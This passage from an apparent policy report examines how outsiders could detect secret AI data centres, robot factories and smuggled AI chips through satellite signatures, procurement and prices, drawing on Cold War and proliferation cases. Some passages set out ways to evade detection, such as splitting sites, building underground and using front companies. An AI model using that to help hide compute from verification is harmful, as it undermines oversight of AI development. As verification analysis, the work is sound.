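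The 10 MW threshold rests on very little evidence. Joshua Clymer built a program that classifies satellite images, and it found every site in his sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Nothing in the sample fell between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be anywhere in that gap. It could also be lower, because intelligence agencies have better images and other sources, and AI may make searching much easier. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find even large sites without being told where to look, since the buildings can be too generic to pick out. Clymer's result suggests that they could, but his sample was small and nobody was trying to hide the sites in it.

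A builder can also divide a large project into small sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe training one model on 100,000 H100s spread over 20 data centres, each with 5,000 chips and drawing about 6 MW. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide sites of that size. They suggest that a government intent on cheating could easily afford a hypothetical 30 percent increase in cost. In their view, tracking the chips from the factories that make them is more reliable.

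Even without concealment, public researchers have data on only part of the world's AI computing capacity. In November 2025 Epoch AI's data covered an estimated 15 percent of the capacity that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A year later, Epoch AI put its coverage at 45 percent, with a range of 30 to 78 percent. It concentrates on the largest sites and on the United States, so most of the rest is probably unexamined rather than hidden. Some of the rest is also hard to measure. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious outdoor fans, yet each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

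### Heat, electricity, exhaust and light

Photographs show how much heat a building could get rid of, and thermal images can show whether it is doing so. SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal images, published one of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with pixels of 3.5 metres, fine enough to make out heat around the cooling systems and substations. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that the site uses 700 MW and that the satellite probably took the image in 2023, about two years before its release. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that the company's newer satellite photographed a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. Both examples come from the seller, and neither shows that thermal images can reveal what a site is for, since a bitcoin mine and an AI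 data centre that use the same amount of power give off the same heat. Clouds also block thermal images.

Electricity use has a similar problem. A data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, while demand in most commercial buildings falls in the evening. But Koopmanschap and Barten list many other customers with flat demand, including smelters, paper mills, chip plants and cold-storage warehouses. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW. To see these demand patterns, an outsider needs the utility's records, which a hostile state would not hand over and which would not include a builder with its own power station.

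Exhaust gases help observers mainly because of the permits they require. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their backup generators burn diesel, and the permit often lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Epoch AI uses these documents to estimate a site's planned power. Satellites can measure some pollutants, so a large gas-fired plant in the desert would probably be detectable from orbit. In an industrial district, its exhaust would mix with that of other sites. A site that buys its power from the grid emits almost no exhaust except when it runs its generators.

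Night lights are probably a weaker signal still. Building crews working at night need lights, as do car parks and workers' housing, so a dark valley that lights up within a few months is a good reason to look more closely. But a finished factory with no human workers could operate in the dark.

### A Soviet enrichment plant in a magazine photograph

Intelligence agencies estimated industrial output from power supplies long before commercial satellites existed. In the 1950s the CIA wanted to know how much uranium the Soviet Union was enriching. The Soviet plants used gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers, and their output was proportional to the electricity they consumed. But the Soviet Union kept electricity data secret for the Urals, where the most important sites were.

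*The Decryption of a Picture*, by Henry Lowenhaupt, describes how his CIA colleague Charles Reeves solved the problem. In August 1958, Reeves found a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk* that showed the control room for the Urals power grid, with a diagram of the network on the wall. Censors had covered the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the picture. Reeves had once run a similar control room for Boston's electricity company, but he had never seen a Soviet one and did not know what the symbols meant.

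Reeves recognised one panel as a hydroelectric station near Perm because its power lines connected in a way he had seen in a trade journal. He identified other stations by counting dots that seemed to represent generators and comparing the counts with British visitors' reports. One line from the north supposedly ended in Sverdlovsk, and a Soviet anniversary book gave its length as 102 miles. When Reeves measured that distance along the railway, he reached Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of the enrichment plant. He also used more than 100 Soviet articles, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and photographs from spy balloons.

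In April 1959 he estimated that the plant used 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 percent. That July an American U-2 spy plane photographed the site, and detailed analysis showed that his estimate was about 10 percent too high.

Reeves's estimate was about as accurate as modern ones from far better images, but it came late. According to Oleg Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, the Soviet Union had founded the closed city around the plant in 1946, and it had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. Reeves also knew where the plant was and roughly what it made, so his task was much easier than discovering an unknown site or working out what an unfamiliar building is for.

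According to *Mission to Birch Woods*, another CIA history, specialists needed months to interpret good photographs of a Soviet nuclear plant, although such photographs had been confidently expected to reveal its power use, cooling water and layout. One reason was that Soviet engineers had designed their own plants instead of copying American ones. Factories designed by an advanced AI could be at least as unfamiliar, so analysts might have clear images early and still take a long time to understand them.

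Reeves's method later became much less useful because centrifuges need little power, and AI chips are becoming more efficient too. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, after five years, new servers could do the same work as those in the 128 MW example on about 12 MW, close to the limit for detection. A leader in a race would probably use the saved power for more computing, keeping its power use high. A rival that only needed to reach a fixed level of capability could shrink its sites instead.

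### Factories for robots, drones and chips

No robot industry exists on the scale that Aschenbrenner imagines, so any account of what one would look like from orbit is inference. That inference is best supported for chip manufacturing. Plants for the most advanced chips are so large and complicated that Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret one infeasible today. They expect secret plants to become feasible as dangerous capabilities require less computing, though such a plant would still be easier to find than the computing sites it supplied.

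Robot assembly would probably be harder to recognise than either, because it needs floor space, parts and loading bays but not a huge cooling plant. The Federation of American Scientists advises that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. An analyst who followed that advice while searching for data centres would dismiss a robot factory as a warehouse.

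Deliveries might not look unusual either. A plant that made a million robots a year and fitted 100 on each truck would send out about 27 trucks a day, which is ordinary traffic for a distribution centre. A million small drones a year, at two kilograms each, would average about five and a half tonnes a day, less than one full truck. Producing the metals, batteries and motors takes much more energy than final assembly, so the strongest signatures are probably at the suppliers, whose sales also leave records.

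The finished robots would need electricity too. If each used 300 watts on average, a million would draw 300 MW, more than twice as much as the servers in the H100 example, and would be easy to see if they were all in one place. Spread out at 1,000 per site, they would be almost impossible to count, because each site would draw only 0.3 MW, as much as many ordinary businesses.

Weapons are easier to identify by their tests than by their factories. Interceptor missiles need stands for firing rocket motors and widely separated storage buildings for explosives. Satellites built to warn of missile attacks can also detect the heat of a launch. Large drone swarms need open space to practise. Small drones can fly indoors, and better simulation could reduce outdoor testing, so these signs are more reliable for missiles than for small robots.

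The kind of industrial explosion that Davidson and Hadshar describe would grow so fast that it would eventually be easy to see. A robot industry that started with one factory of 100,000 square metres and doubled every year would cover about 100 square kilometres after ten years, which anyone could see in free satellite images. But a warning would be most useful in the early years, and after three years the industry would have the floor space of only eight such factories, which would not stand out in a country with thousands of industrial buildings.

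### Building underground

A state that worries about satellites could put its most important sites inside a mountain, as the Soviet Union did with a plutonium complex at Zheleznogorsk in Siberia. Soviet planners had worried about visible signatures from the start. In 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the atomic project, wrote to Lavrenti Beria, who ran it for Stalin, that steam from cooling towers would reveal the first plutonium plant. He proposed moving the plant next to a lake, which could absorb the heat without towers. Others objected that the lake would help enemy pilots navigate, but Kurchatov answered that the region was full of lakes of similar shape. The plant was built where he wanted, as Bukharin recounts.

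If the site with 100,000 H100s were built under rock, cameras couldn't see it, but it would still have to get rid of about 160 MW of heat. It could do that by warming four cubic metres of water by 10 degrees Celsius every second. Once mixed in, this water would warm a river carrying 1,000 cubic metres a second by only about 0.04 degrees. The water would be hotter near the outlet, and a thermal satellite might detect it there if somebody knew which stretch of river to check.

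A power line to an empty hillside is suspicious, but a small reactor inside the hill would need no line. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States already has at least 100 naval reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts, and they think a state could covertly power a set of scattered sites with such reactors. Seismic sensors can pick up vibration from underground cooling equipment, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the sensors have to be close to the site and that dampening might hide the vibration. Seismic sensors can therefore help confirm a suspicion but are little use for searching a whole country.

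Digging also gives away an underground site, and the amount of rock to remove depends on the size of the rooms. The 100,000 chips might need 20,000 square metres of floor, based on the building size Koopmanschap and Barten use. With ceilings five metres high, builders would have to remove 100,000 cubic metres of rock, or about 27 truckloads a day for a year at ten cubic metres each. A mine or a road tunnel would be a believable cover story. A robot factory with 500,000 square metres of floor and ceilings ten metres high would require 50 times as much digging, or nearly 1,400 truckloads a day for a year. The Soviet Union had more than 27,000 prisoners working at Zheleznogorsk in 1953. Robots could do the prisoners' work, but the amount of rock would be the same. Building underground is therefore a realistic way to hide computing or a small weapons workshop, but a very poor way to hide mass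 production.

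## Procurement as evidence

A builder can hide a factory under a mountain but still has to equip it, and may need foreign companies to supply some of the equipment. Orders often go out before construction starts, so a purchase can reveal a programme earlier than a satellite image can. According to *Illicit Trade Networks* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2020), secret weapons programmes keep buying abroad despite this risk because a nuclear or missile programme needs hundreds or even thousands of specialised goods, and most developing countries cannot make them reliably or afford to set up whole industries to do so.

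Such orders attract attention because few companies make the goods, and their sales staff know what the usual customers buy. They may well remember an unfamiliar trading company that asks for an unusually strong alloy. Many governments also require exporters of sensitive dual-use goods to apply for a licence and name the final user, which leaves a record even if the application is false. To get around this, buyers order through front companies that hide who wants the goods, and route shipments through countries with weak rules. Albright's institute scored the trade controls of 200 countries and territories for 2019 and 2020 and found that about 120 had no general export controls.

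### The A. Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, went to work in 1972 for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the European uranium enrichment consortium. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer 2005) dates Pakistan's first purchases from Urenco's suppliers to August 1975, when a physicist at its embassy in Belgium asked a Dutch company for the devices that control centrifuge motors. That December Khan left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978. The United States cut off aid in April 1979 after learning of the enrichment plant, more than three and a half years after the purchases began.

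Dutch intelligence had started monitoring Khan soon after he took the job, but American officials wanted to keep watching him and twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help and imposed no meaningful sanctions.

In the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed so he could sell the rest. Western intelligence services knew what he was buying, but apparently missed the change because they believed he was buying only for Pakistan. Over the next two decades his network supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea.

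Libya was the most ambitious customer. In 2000 it ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges, each of which needed about 100 parts. Khan's chief lieutenant gave a Malaysian engineering company a $13 million contract for 25,000 aluminium components, and the company later said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. US agencies had by then penetrated the network. The agencies knew by 2000 that centrifuge shipments were going to Libya, according to *Case Study: Libya* (2005) by the WMD Commission, a panel President Bush appointed to review US intelligence on weapons of mass destruction.

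In early October 2003, American and Italian authorities diverted a German-flagged ship, the BBC China, to the Italian port of Taranto. According to Tobey's *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (2017), they removed five containers holding thousands of centrifuge parts, listed in the ship's papers as "used machine parts". This was the fourth shipment from a Malaysian factory, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023). The search missed another container, which reached Libya aboard the same ship in March 2004. Libya had renounced its weapons programmes in December 2003, and its leader, Muammar Qadhafi, reported the delivery himself.

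The seizure came 28 years after Pakistan's first orders and roughly 18 years after Khan turned to exporting. Part of the delay was deliberate. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, argued that agents had to resist acting on their first piece of evidence, because a network that lost only its visible members would grow back. Waiting let the CIA learn more, but it also gave Khan's customers more time to receive parts.

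In 1999 US analysts thought Libya might have a nuclear bomb by 2015. In 2001, after new intelligence on its foreign suppliers, they moved the date to 2007. The WMD Commission called the 2007 date unrealistic and blamed it partly on a habit of treating purchases as proof of capability. The Los Angeles Times (2008), reporting on an IAEA investigation, found that Libya had bought centrifuges but never enriched uranium with them. Much of the equipment was hardly unpacked. Libya lacked expertise more than parts, so a builder with advanced AI would probably have less trouble using what it bought. Analysts who learned from Libya to discount purchases might underestimate how quickly such a builder could use them.

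### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In March 2001, US agencies received reports that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. They obtained samples from a shipment seized overseas, so analysts could measure exactly what Iraq had ordered, but the analysts disagreed about why Iraq wanted the tubes.

The CIA thought the tubes were for uranium centrifuges, and the Army's experts on conventional weapons supported that view by judging that the tubes would make poor rocket bodies. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and were probably for 81-millimetre rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the IAEA agreed. An official estimate in October 2002 nevertheless adopted the CIA's view and treated the tubes as compelling evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. American investigators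 who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found that the programme had ended in 1991 and that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes.

The WMD Commission's *Case Study: Iraq* traces the mistake to analysts asking whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge. Because the tubes could, analysts set aside the fact that rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996 used tubes of the same size and material. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA took this for a cover story. Its analysts also remembered that in 1991 inspectors had found a nuclear programme far more advanced than any agency had suspected, and they did not want to underestimate Iraq again.

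Iraq had asked for tubes made to such exact measurements that CIA analysts thought rockets could not require them. The investigators found that Iraqi engineers wanted to make their rockets more accurate, but their boss demanded quick results and they had no time to work out why the rockets missed. They tightened the specifications without knowing whether that would help. Some also wanted to look as if they were doing something about the problem.

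The same year, the United States launched a programme for stopping ships that carry weapons parts, which helped get the BBC China into port. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) warned that such seizures depend critically on intelligence, and that the tubes showed how wrong intelligence could be. In the Libyan case, agencies had sources inside the network who knew where the parts were going, whereas in Iraq they had little beyond the tubes.

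### Counting smuggled AI chips

Advanced AI chips depend on even fewer companies than centrifuges do. Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Most leading AI chips also need advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and Taiwan's TSMC does most of that work. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processors. Company accounts and analysts' estimates therefore give a fair idea of how many chips the world produces. The chips are much harder to follow once a distributor has sold them.

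The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia adapted its chips to run just below the limits, in one case by blowing tiny electrical fuses on a finished chip to slow its connections. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) reports that officials understood by December that the rules were not working as intended, but the government took until October 2023 to close the gap. The recognition lag was about two months and the response lag about ten. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China in that period, some of it for other kinds of chips. There was almost no large-scale smuggling while the adapted chips were legal, because buyers hardly needed it.

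Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips smugglers moved into China after that. The researchers worked from both ends of the trade:

1. They collected public allegations from 2024 and 2025 of chips leaving legitimate sales channels, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived in China. Then they scaled it up on the assumption that investigators and reporters had detected only about a quarter of the trade. This gave a median of about 530,000.
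2. They multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sold a year, using newspaper reports that had found 70 to 100 sellers. After adding an allowance for chips that bypass dealers, they got about 700,000.
3. They combined the results, giving the first more weight. Their median is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

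The median would be about a third of all AI computing capacity in China. It depends heavily on the detection rate, which the researchers chose partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If every allegation were true, 300,000 detected chips would mean a total of 375,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 3 million at 10 percent, and the researchers consider both rates plausible. Their two methods also share some cases, so the errors may run in the same direction and the true range may be wider than the published one.

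CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave an earlier estimate, for 2024 alone. CNAS researchers drew on reports from six news outlets and found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The table also includes an estimate from the newsletter ChinaTalk, as Epoch AI reports it.

| Estimate | Years | Median | 90 percent range |
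|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates are close but not independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's count of sellers follows CNAS's method.

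Official records reveal far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government procurement records and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. In trade data, it found another 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together these are worth less than one percent of the $2.5 billion in servers that US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting. But unlike the larger estimates, the procurement records name the buyers, most of whom have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry.

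### From a total to an owner

Outsiders can roughly estimate how many chips are missing without knowing where they are. According to reporting that Epoch AI cites, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. About 50,000 are therefore unaccounted for, and nobody has proved that they went to China.

Satellites would be little help in finding smuggled chips. If all 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were in one place, they would draw roughly 660 MW, and the site would be among the largest in the world. But one Chinese dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Even an order of 2,400, which cost $120 million, would need only about 3 MW, well below the size at which sites stand out in satellite images.

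Legal chips are easier to assign to an owner than smuggled ones. Epoch AI calculates that at the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the computing capacity it tracks. These figures come from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, so they are totals for each company rather than lists of individual chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a "significant minority" of capacity to the category "Other" and does not model smuggled chips separately.

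The owner of AI chips is not always the user, since cloud companies rent out much of what they own. In September 2026 Epoch AI published separate estimates of how much capacity five leading AI developers use and what they use it for (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*). Outsiders struggle to establish which chips a company has, even when they know the company well. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model on H800s, which could legally be sold to China until October 2023. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, claimed that DeepSeek and its parent company also had at least 10,000 banned H100s. CSIS notes that several of DeepSeek's engineering tricks make most sense on H800s, but that this does not rule out other chips.

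A rival government can still use the total to put an upper limit on a secret project's computing power, though it doesn't help them find the project. If Epoch AI's upper figure is right, a secret Chinese project running only on smuggled chips could have had at most 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

### Magnets, actuators and batteries

Robots and drones need parts from concentrated industries too, and China dominates most of them. It makes about nine-tenths of the world's strongest permanent magnets, which go into electric motors, and more than three-quarters of its lithium-ion battery cells. Actuators, the motor and gear assemblies that move a robot's joints, come from a wider group of companies. Japanese firms have long led in making the precision gears, and Chinese ones are catching up.

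How much a robot buildup would stand out depends on the size of the market for each part. Suppose a builder wanted a million humanoid robots, each with 2 kilowatt-hours of batteries, 3 kilograms of magnets and 30 powered joints.

| Input | Needed for a million robots | Compared with current industry |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 2 gigawatt-hours | About 0.2 percent of the more than 1,000 gigawatt-hours sold in 2024 |
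| Magnets | 3,000 tonnes | Under 2 percent of world output of over 200,000 tonnes |
| Actuators | 30 million | About nine times as many joints as in all the industrial robots installed in 2024 |

Battery makers would not notice a robot builder's order, and magnet makers might not either, but makers of precision gears certainly would, at least until humanoid robots become common products. The builder could avoid them by making its own gears, and outsiders would then have to look for purchases of machine tools and steel, which have many other uses. Ten million robots would require 30,000 tonnes of magnets, and other buyers would probably face shortages and higher prices.

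In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for several rare earths and magnets that contain them, so its officials can see which foreign companies want these magnets. They could probably see an American robot buildup, unless the United States had first built its own magnet industry. A Chinese buildup would use domestic suppliers, so foreign companies would have no unusual orders to report. Procurement is therefore weaker evidence against the countries most likely to lead in robotics than it was against Pakistan or Libya.

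One small purchase of foreign parts may be enough to start a drone industry, though the drones can depend on imported parts for much longer than their makers would like. The Wisconsin Project's *A New Game of Whack-a-Mole* and its companion report follow the supply of parts to Iran's Shahed drones. Leaked US diplomatic cables say that Iran probably bought as many as 34 engines from the German company Limbach in 2005 and 2006, through front companies in the Netherlands and Taiwan. By March 2011 an Iranian company was advertising copies. Iran and then Russia went on to mass-produce drones with engines of this design, and Russia used its version nearly 4,500 times in one month. The original purchase would have equipped fewer than three dozen drones, so anyone judging the threat by the number of engines would have seen almost none. The drones still need imported electronics, and Russia reportedly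 relies on Western manufacturers for up to 40 percent of the components in its version.

### Enforcement and location checks

The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has little money for the job. CNAS put its 2025 budget at $191 million, of which about $55 million went to enforcement. CNAS estimates that smugglers probably made about $140 million from just three reported cases. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* (2025) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that year there was "no evidence" of smuggling. In March 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against the Supermicro employees.

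Smugglers can replace a front company faster than officials can ban one. In 2024 the bureau began requiring licences for controlled goods going to particular addresses, because more than 1,400 companies had registered at sixteen of them. One procurement network had been buying American parts for Iran's military since 2007, and prosecutors revealed its full extent only in 2024. In October 2025 the bureau listed one of the office addresses the network had used, but the agent who registered companies there had moved out that January.

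Congress is considering ways to track the chips themselves. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to build in location checks, and a House committee approved it in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*). In May the Senate passed a separate bill to reward people who report smuggling (NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*). That month Dorsey (2026) was still urging Congress to adopt location checks, noting that developers had already demonstrated one method on Nvidia H100s (*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*).

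That method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a server at a known location. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. An owner could slow the reply to make the chip seem farther away but could not make it seem closer. CNAS proposes requiring foreign buyers to prove regularly that their chips are outside China as a condition of importing them.

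Regulators could then learn within weeks that a chip had stopped responding, and know who had bought it, instead of discovering years later that 50,000 were missing. But a smuggler can disconnect the chip, and the checks would not cover chips made in China or show what any chip was being used for. They also would not help other countries monitor an American project, because its chips would be where the rules allow them to be.

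## Prices, shipping and money as evidence

Procurement records help only if somebody keeps them honestly or reports a suspicious order, but evidence from prices doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation. A programme that buys a great deal of copper leaves less for everyone else, and the other buyers bid up the price even if they don't know why copper is scarce.

Share prices can also move before the big orders go out, because some people know about the orders in advance. An engineer on a secret project, or a manager whom a ministry has asked for a very large quotation, can buy shares in the supplier. An outsider who sees those shares climb can guess that someone has inside information.

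### Alchian and the hydrogen bomb

In the early 1950s Armen Alchian was an economist at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US military. He wanted to know which metal went into the new hydrogen bomb, and RAND's engineers and physicists would not tell him. *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) recounts that he looked in a government yearbook for companies that made the likely candidates, such as lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium, and got their share prices from a stockbroker. Only the Lithium Corporation of America's share price rose sharply. Alchian wrote a memo, which RAND soon made him withdraw.

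He was right. On 1 March 1954 the United States set off Castle Bravo, its first hydrogen bomb with solid lithium fuel, which exploded with the force of 15 million tonnes of TNT. RAND had destroyed the memo, so Newhard rebuilt the study from old newspaper listings. His prices give these changes:

| Company | Two months before the test | From the test to the end of 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corporation of America | +73% | +224% |
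| Beryllium Corporation | +10% | +49% |
| American Smelting and Refining (thallium) | +2% | +57% |
| Metal Hydrides (thorium) | −12% | +84% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | +5% | +36% |

The lithium shares rose 461 percent in 1954. They gained 48 percent in the three weeks after the test, although the government had announced only an "atomic device" and the *New York Times* did not report a hydrogen bomb until 14 March. The price of lithium was a much weaker clue. It rose about 18 percent from 1953 to 1954 but was still lower than in 1952.

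The evidence is weaker than the anecdote, however. Alchian remembered the shares going from $2 or $3 in August 1953 to about $13 in December, but they ended that year at $5.125. *Explosive returns* (Struby 2024) finds a rise of just over 20 percent in those months. The shares' returns became significantly different from their normal returns earlier in 1953 in mid-November. But the result was no longer significant at the 95 percent level when Struby ended the comparison period in June instead of July. With data from later in 1954 added, the difference was generally insignificant until the end of March, after the nuclear test.

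There were also public reasons to buy, and traders may have acted on those alone. On 30 November the company reported nine-month profits almost seven times those of the year before, and demand for lithium in greases and ceramics was growing. *Popular Science* had speculated in 1952 that lithium might go into hydrogen bombs, and on 28 January 1954 the *Wall Street Journal* called lithium the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb.

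Even if the shares did reflect secret information, they did so only about 29 months after the Atomic Energy Commission agreed, in June 1951, to produce lithium for possible use in the bomb, and three and a half months before the test.

Alchian also knew that the bomb existed and had only a handful of metals to consider. Anyone who searched the whole stock market for unusual rises would have found plenty that had nothing to do with weapons. His method also depends on small, specialised companies. Newhard left out DuPont and Westinghouse because nuclear materials were too small a part of their business to affect their share prices. Some of the trading that may have helped Alchian would now be illegal under later American restrictions on insider trading. Newhard suggests that foreign stock exchanges could reveal other governments' secret programmes, but that would work only where those governments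 buy from listed companies.

### The Soviet grain purchases of 1972

In July and August 1972 the Soviet Union bought about 440 million bushels of American wheat for roughly $700 million. Luttrell (1973), in *The Russian Wheat Deal*, puts the purchase at 30 percent of average annual US production. The price of wheat almost tripled, from $1.51 a bushel in August 1972 to $4.45 a year later, but the Soviet Union had already contracted at fixed prices.

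John Fialka reported in the *Washington Star* that two Soviet teams had arrived in Washington at the end of June. One negotiated a grain credit agreement with the government while the other telephoned grain companies from a hotel suite. When traders from Cargill, one of the largest companies, brought up wheat, the Soviet buyers changed the subject back to corn. Most of the companies were privately owned, so nobody could watch their share prices as Alchian had done. The companies were also competitors and kept their sales secret from each other.

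Government policy also weakened the price signal. The United States paid exporters the difference between the domestic wheat price and a lower target export price, which it held down for weeks after the buying began. The subsidy grew as the domestic price rose, so the foreign buyer did not pay the increase.

Futures traders, who agree today on a price for later delivery, also failed to foresee how far prices would rise. On 15 August they priced wheat for delivery the following May at $1.85, only a few cents above the price at the time. The actual price that May was $2.71. Luttrell attributes part of the unexpected rise to later events, including bad harvests elsewhere and a collapse in Peru's output of fish meal, an animal feed.

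Even the sellers seem to have been surprised. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the accounts of five of the six exporters. GAO's *Exporters' Profits On Sales Of U.S. Wheat To Russia* reports results ranging from a profit of 2 cents a bushel to a loss of 1.9 cents on the main class of wheat. The companies had not stocked up beforehand, which suggests they either had no inside information or did not use it.

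*Soviet Grain, an Intelligence Failure?* (Marshall, 1973), a memo to national security adviser Henry Kissinger, concluded that the CIA's key analysts had estimated Soviet grain needs fairly accurately. In March 1972 they thought it almost certain that Moscow would buy more grain. On 19 July they passed on unconfirmed reports of purchases worth $500 million, and by 10 August they had counted 21.6 million tons of grain and soybeans. But their reports gave no clear warning, and senior officials at the Department of Agriculture had indicated that they didn't want them. After decades of surpluses, the department welcomed a large foreign buyer.

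The department's futures-market regulator collected reports on the exporters' positions. GAO thinks these reports could have alerted the officials who ran the subsidy, but those officials were not receiving them. The subsidy continued until late September, about two months after the CIA's July report. In October 1973 the department began requiring exporters to report their commitments, but GAO found continuing problems with accuracy and timeliness. Time's *Another Soviet Grain Sting* reports that Washington also negotiated a long-term sales agreement in 1975 to reduce the secrecy, though the title suggests that the agreement did not work well.

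### How much a secret programme could buy

A rough calculation shows how large a purchase has to be before it stands out. When a new buyer enters a market, the price has to rise until other buyers use less and producers sell more, by enough to cover the new purchases:

price rise ≈ the programme's share of world consumption ÷ responsiveness

Responsiveness here means the percentage of world consumption that lower use and higher output together make available for each 1 percent rise in price. Over a few months it is low for most metals, because mines and factories can't expand quickly. If it is 0.3, a programme that buys 1 percent of world consumption raises the price by about 3.3 percent.

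Suppose also that the price normally moves by about 6 percent in a month, which is realistic for copper, and that analysts ignore moves smaller than twice that, or 12 percent. The programme can then buy up to 12 × 0.3 = 3.6 percent of world consumption before they react. For copper, that is nearly a million of the roughly 27 million tonnes consumed each year, enough for almost 100 million humanoid robots a year if each contains 10 kilograms. The limit is much tighter for the strongest permanent magnets, where 3.6 percent of a 200,000-tonne market is 7,200 tonnes, enough for 2.4 million robots at 3 kilograms each.

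A programme that increased its purchases gradually over a year could take more of the market, because random price changes accumulate roughly with the square root of time. Normal price variation over a year would be about 21 percent instead of 6, so the programme could reach about 12 percent of the market, and more if producers expanded in the meantime.

The wheat deal is a reason to distrust the exact figures. The Soviet Union bought about 12 million tonnes, or 3.5 percent of the world harvest, which by this formula should have raised the price by about 12 percent. The actual rise was far larger. Other causes contributed, but most wheat never leaves the country that grows it, so the purchase was a much larger share of the wheat for sale on the world market than of the harvest. Prices also jump when traders expect a buyer to come back for more.

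Analysts could lower the alarm threshold, but they would get more false alarms. If monthly price changes follow a bell curve, a rise more than two standard deviations above the average happens by chance in about 2.3 percent of months. An analyst tracking 50 materials would see about 14 such rises a year even if there were no secret programme.

### Memory chips, turbines and copper

AI has already raised some prices and lengthened some waiting times, and these changes show how hard it is to infer buyers' purposes from their demand. Memory chip prices rose steeply in late 2025 and early 2026 as manufacturers shifted more of their capacity to the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors use, leaving less for phones and computers. Makers of large gas turbines had filled their order books years ahead, and buyers of large transformers often waited two years or more.

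Demand for electrical transformers was visibly high, mostly because of the well-known boom in AI investment. But the same kind of transformer can supply a data centre, a steelworks or a weapons laboratory. A state that ordered 2 percent of the world's transformers for a secret programme would only have lengthened an already long queue.

Copper prices are even harder to interpret. They reached record highs in late 2025, when data centres and power grids needed more copper. But a deadly accident had also stopped production at Indonesia's Grasberg mine, one of the world's largest, and traders were shipping copper to the United States in case Washington imposed tariffs. An analyst looking for a hidden buildup would have to subtract these effects, and each estimate could easily be off by more than the buildup's own effect on the price.

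### Ships, oil tanks, customs records and company accounts

Other commercial data track the goods themselves, which helps narrow down who is buying. International rules require larger ships to broadcast their identity and position. The ships also report their draught, or how deep they sit in the water, so outsiders can tell whether a tanker or ore carrier is loaded. Outsiders learn much less about a container ship's cargo, because draught doesn't show what is in the containers.

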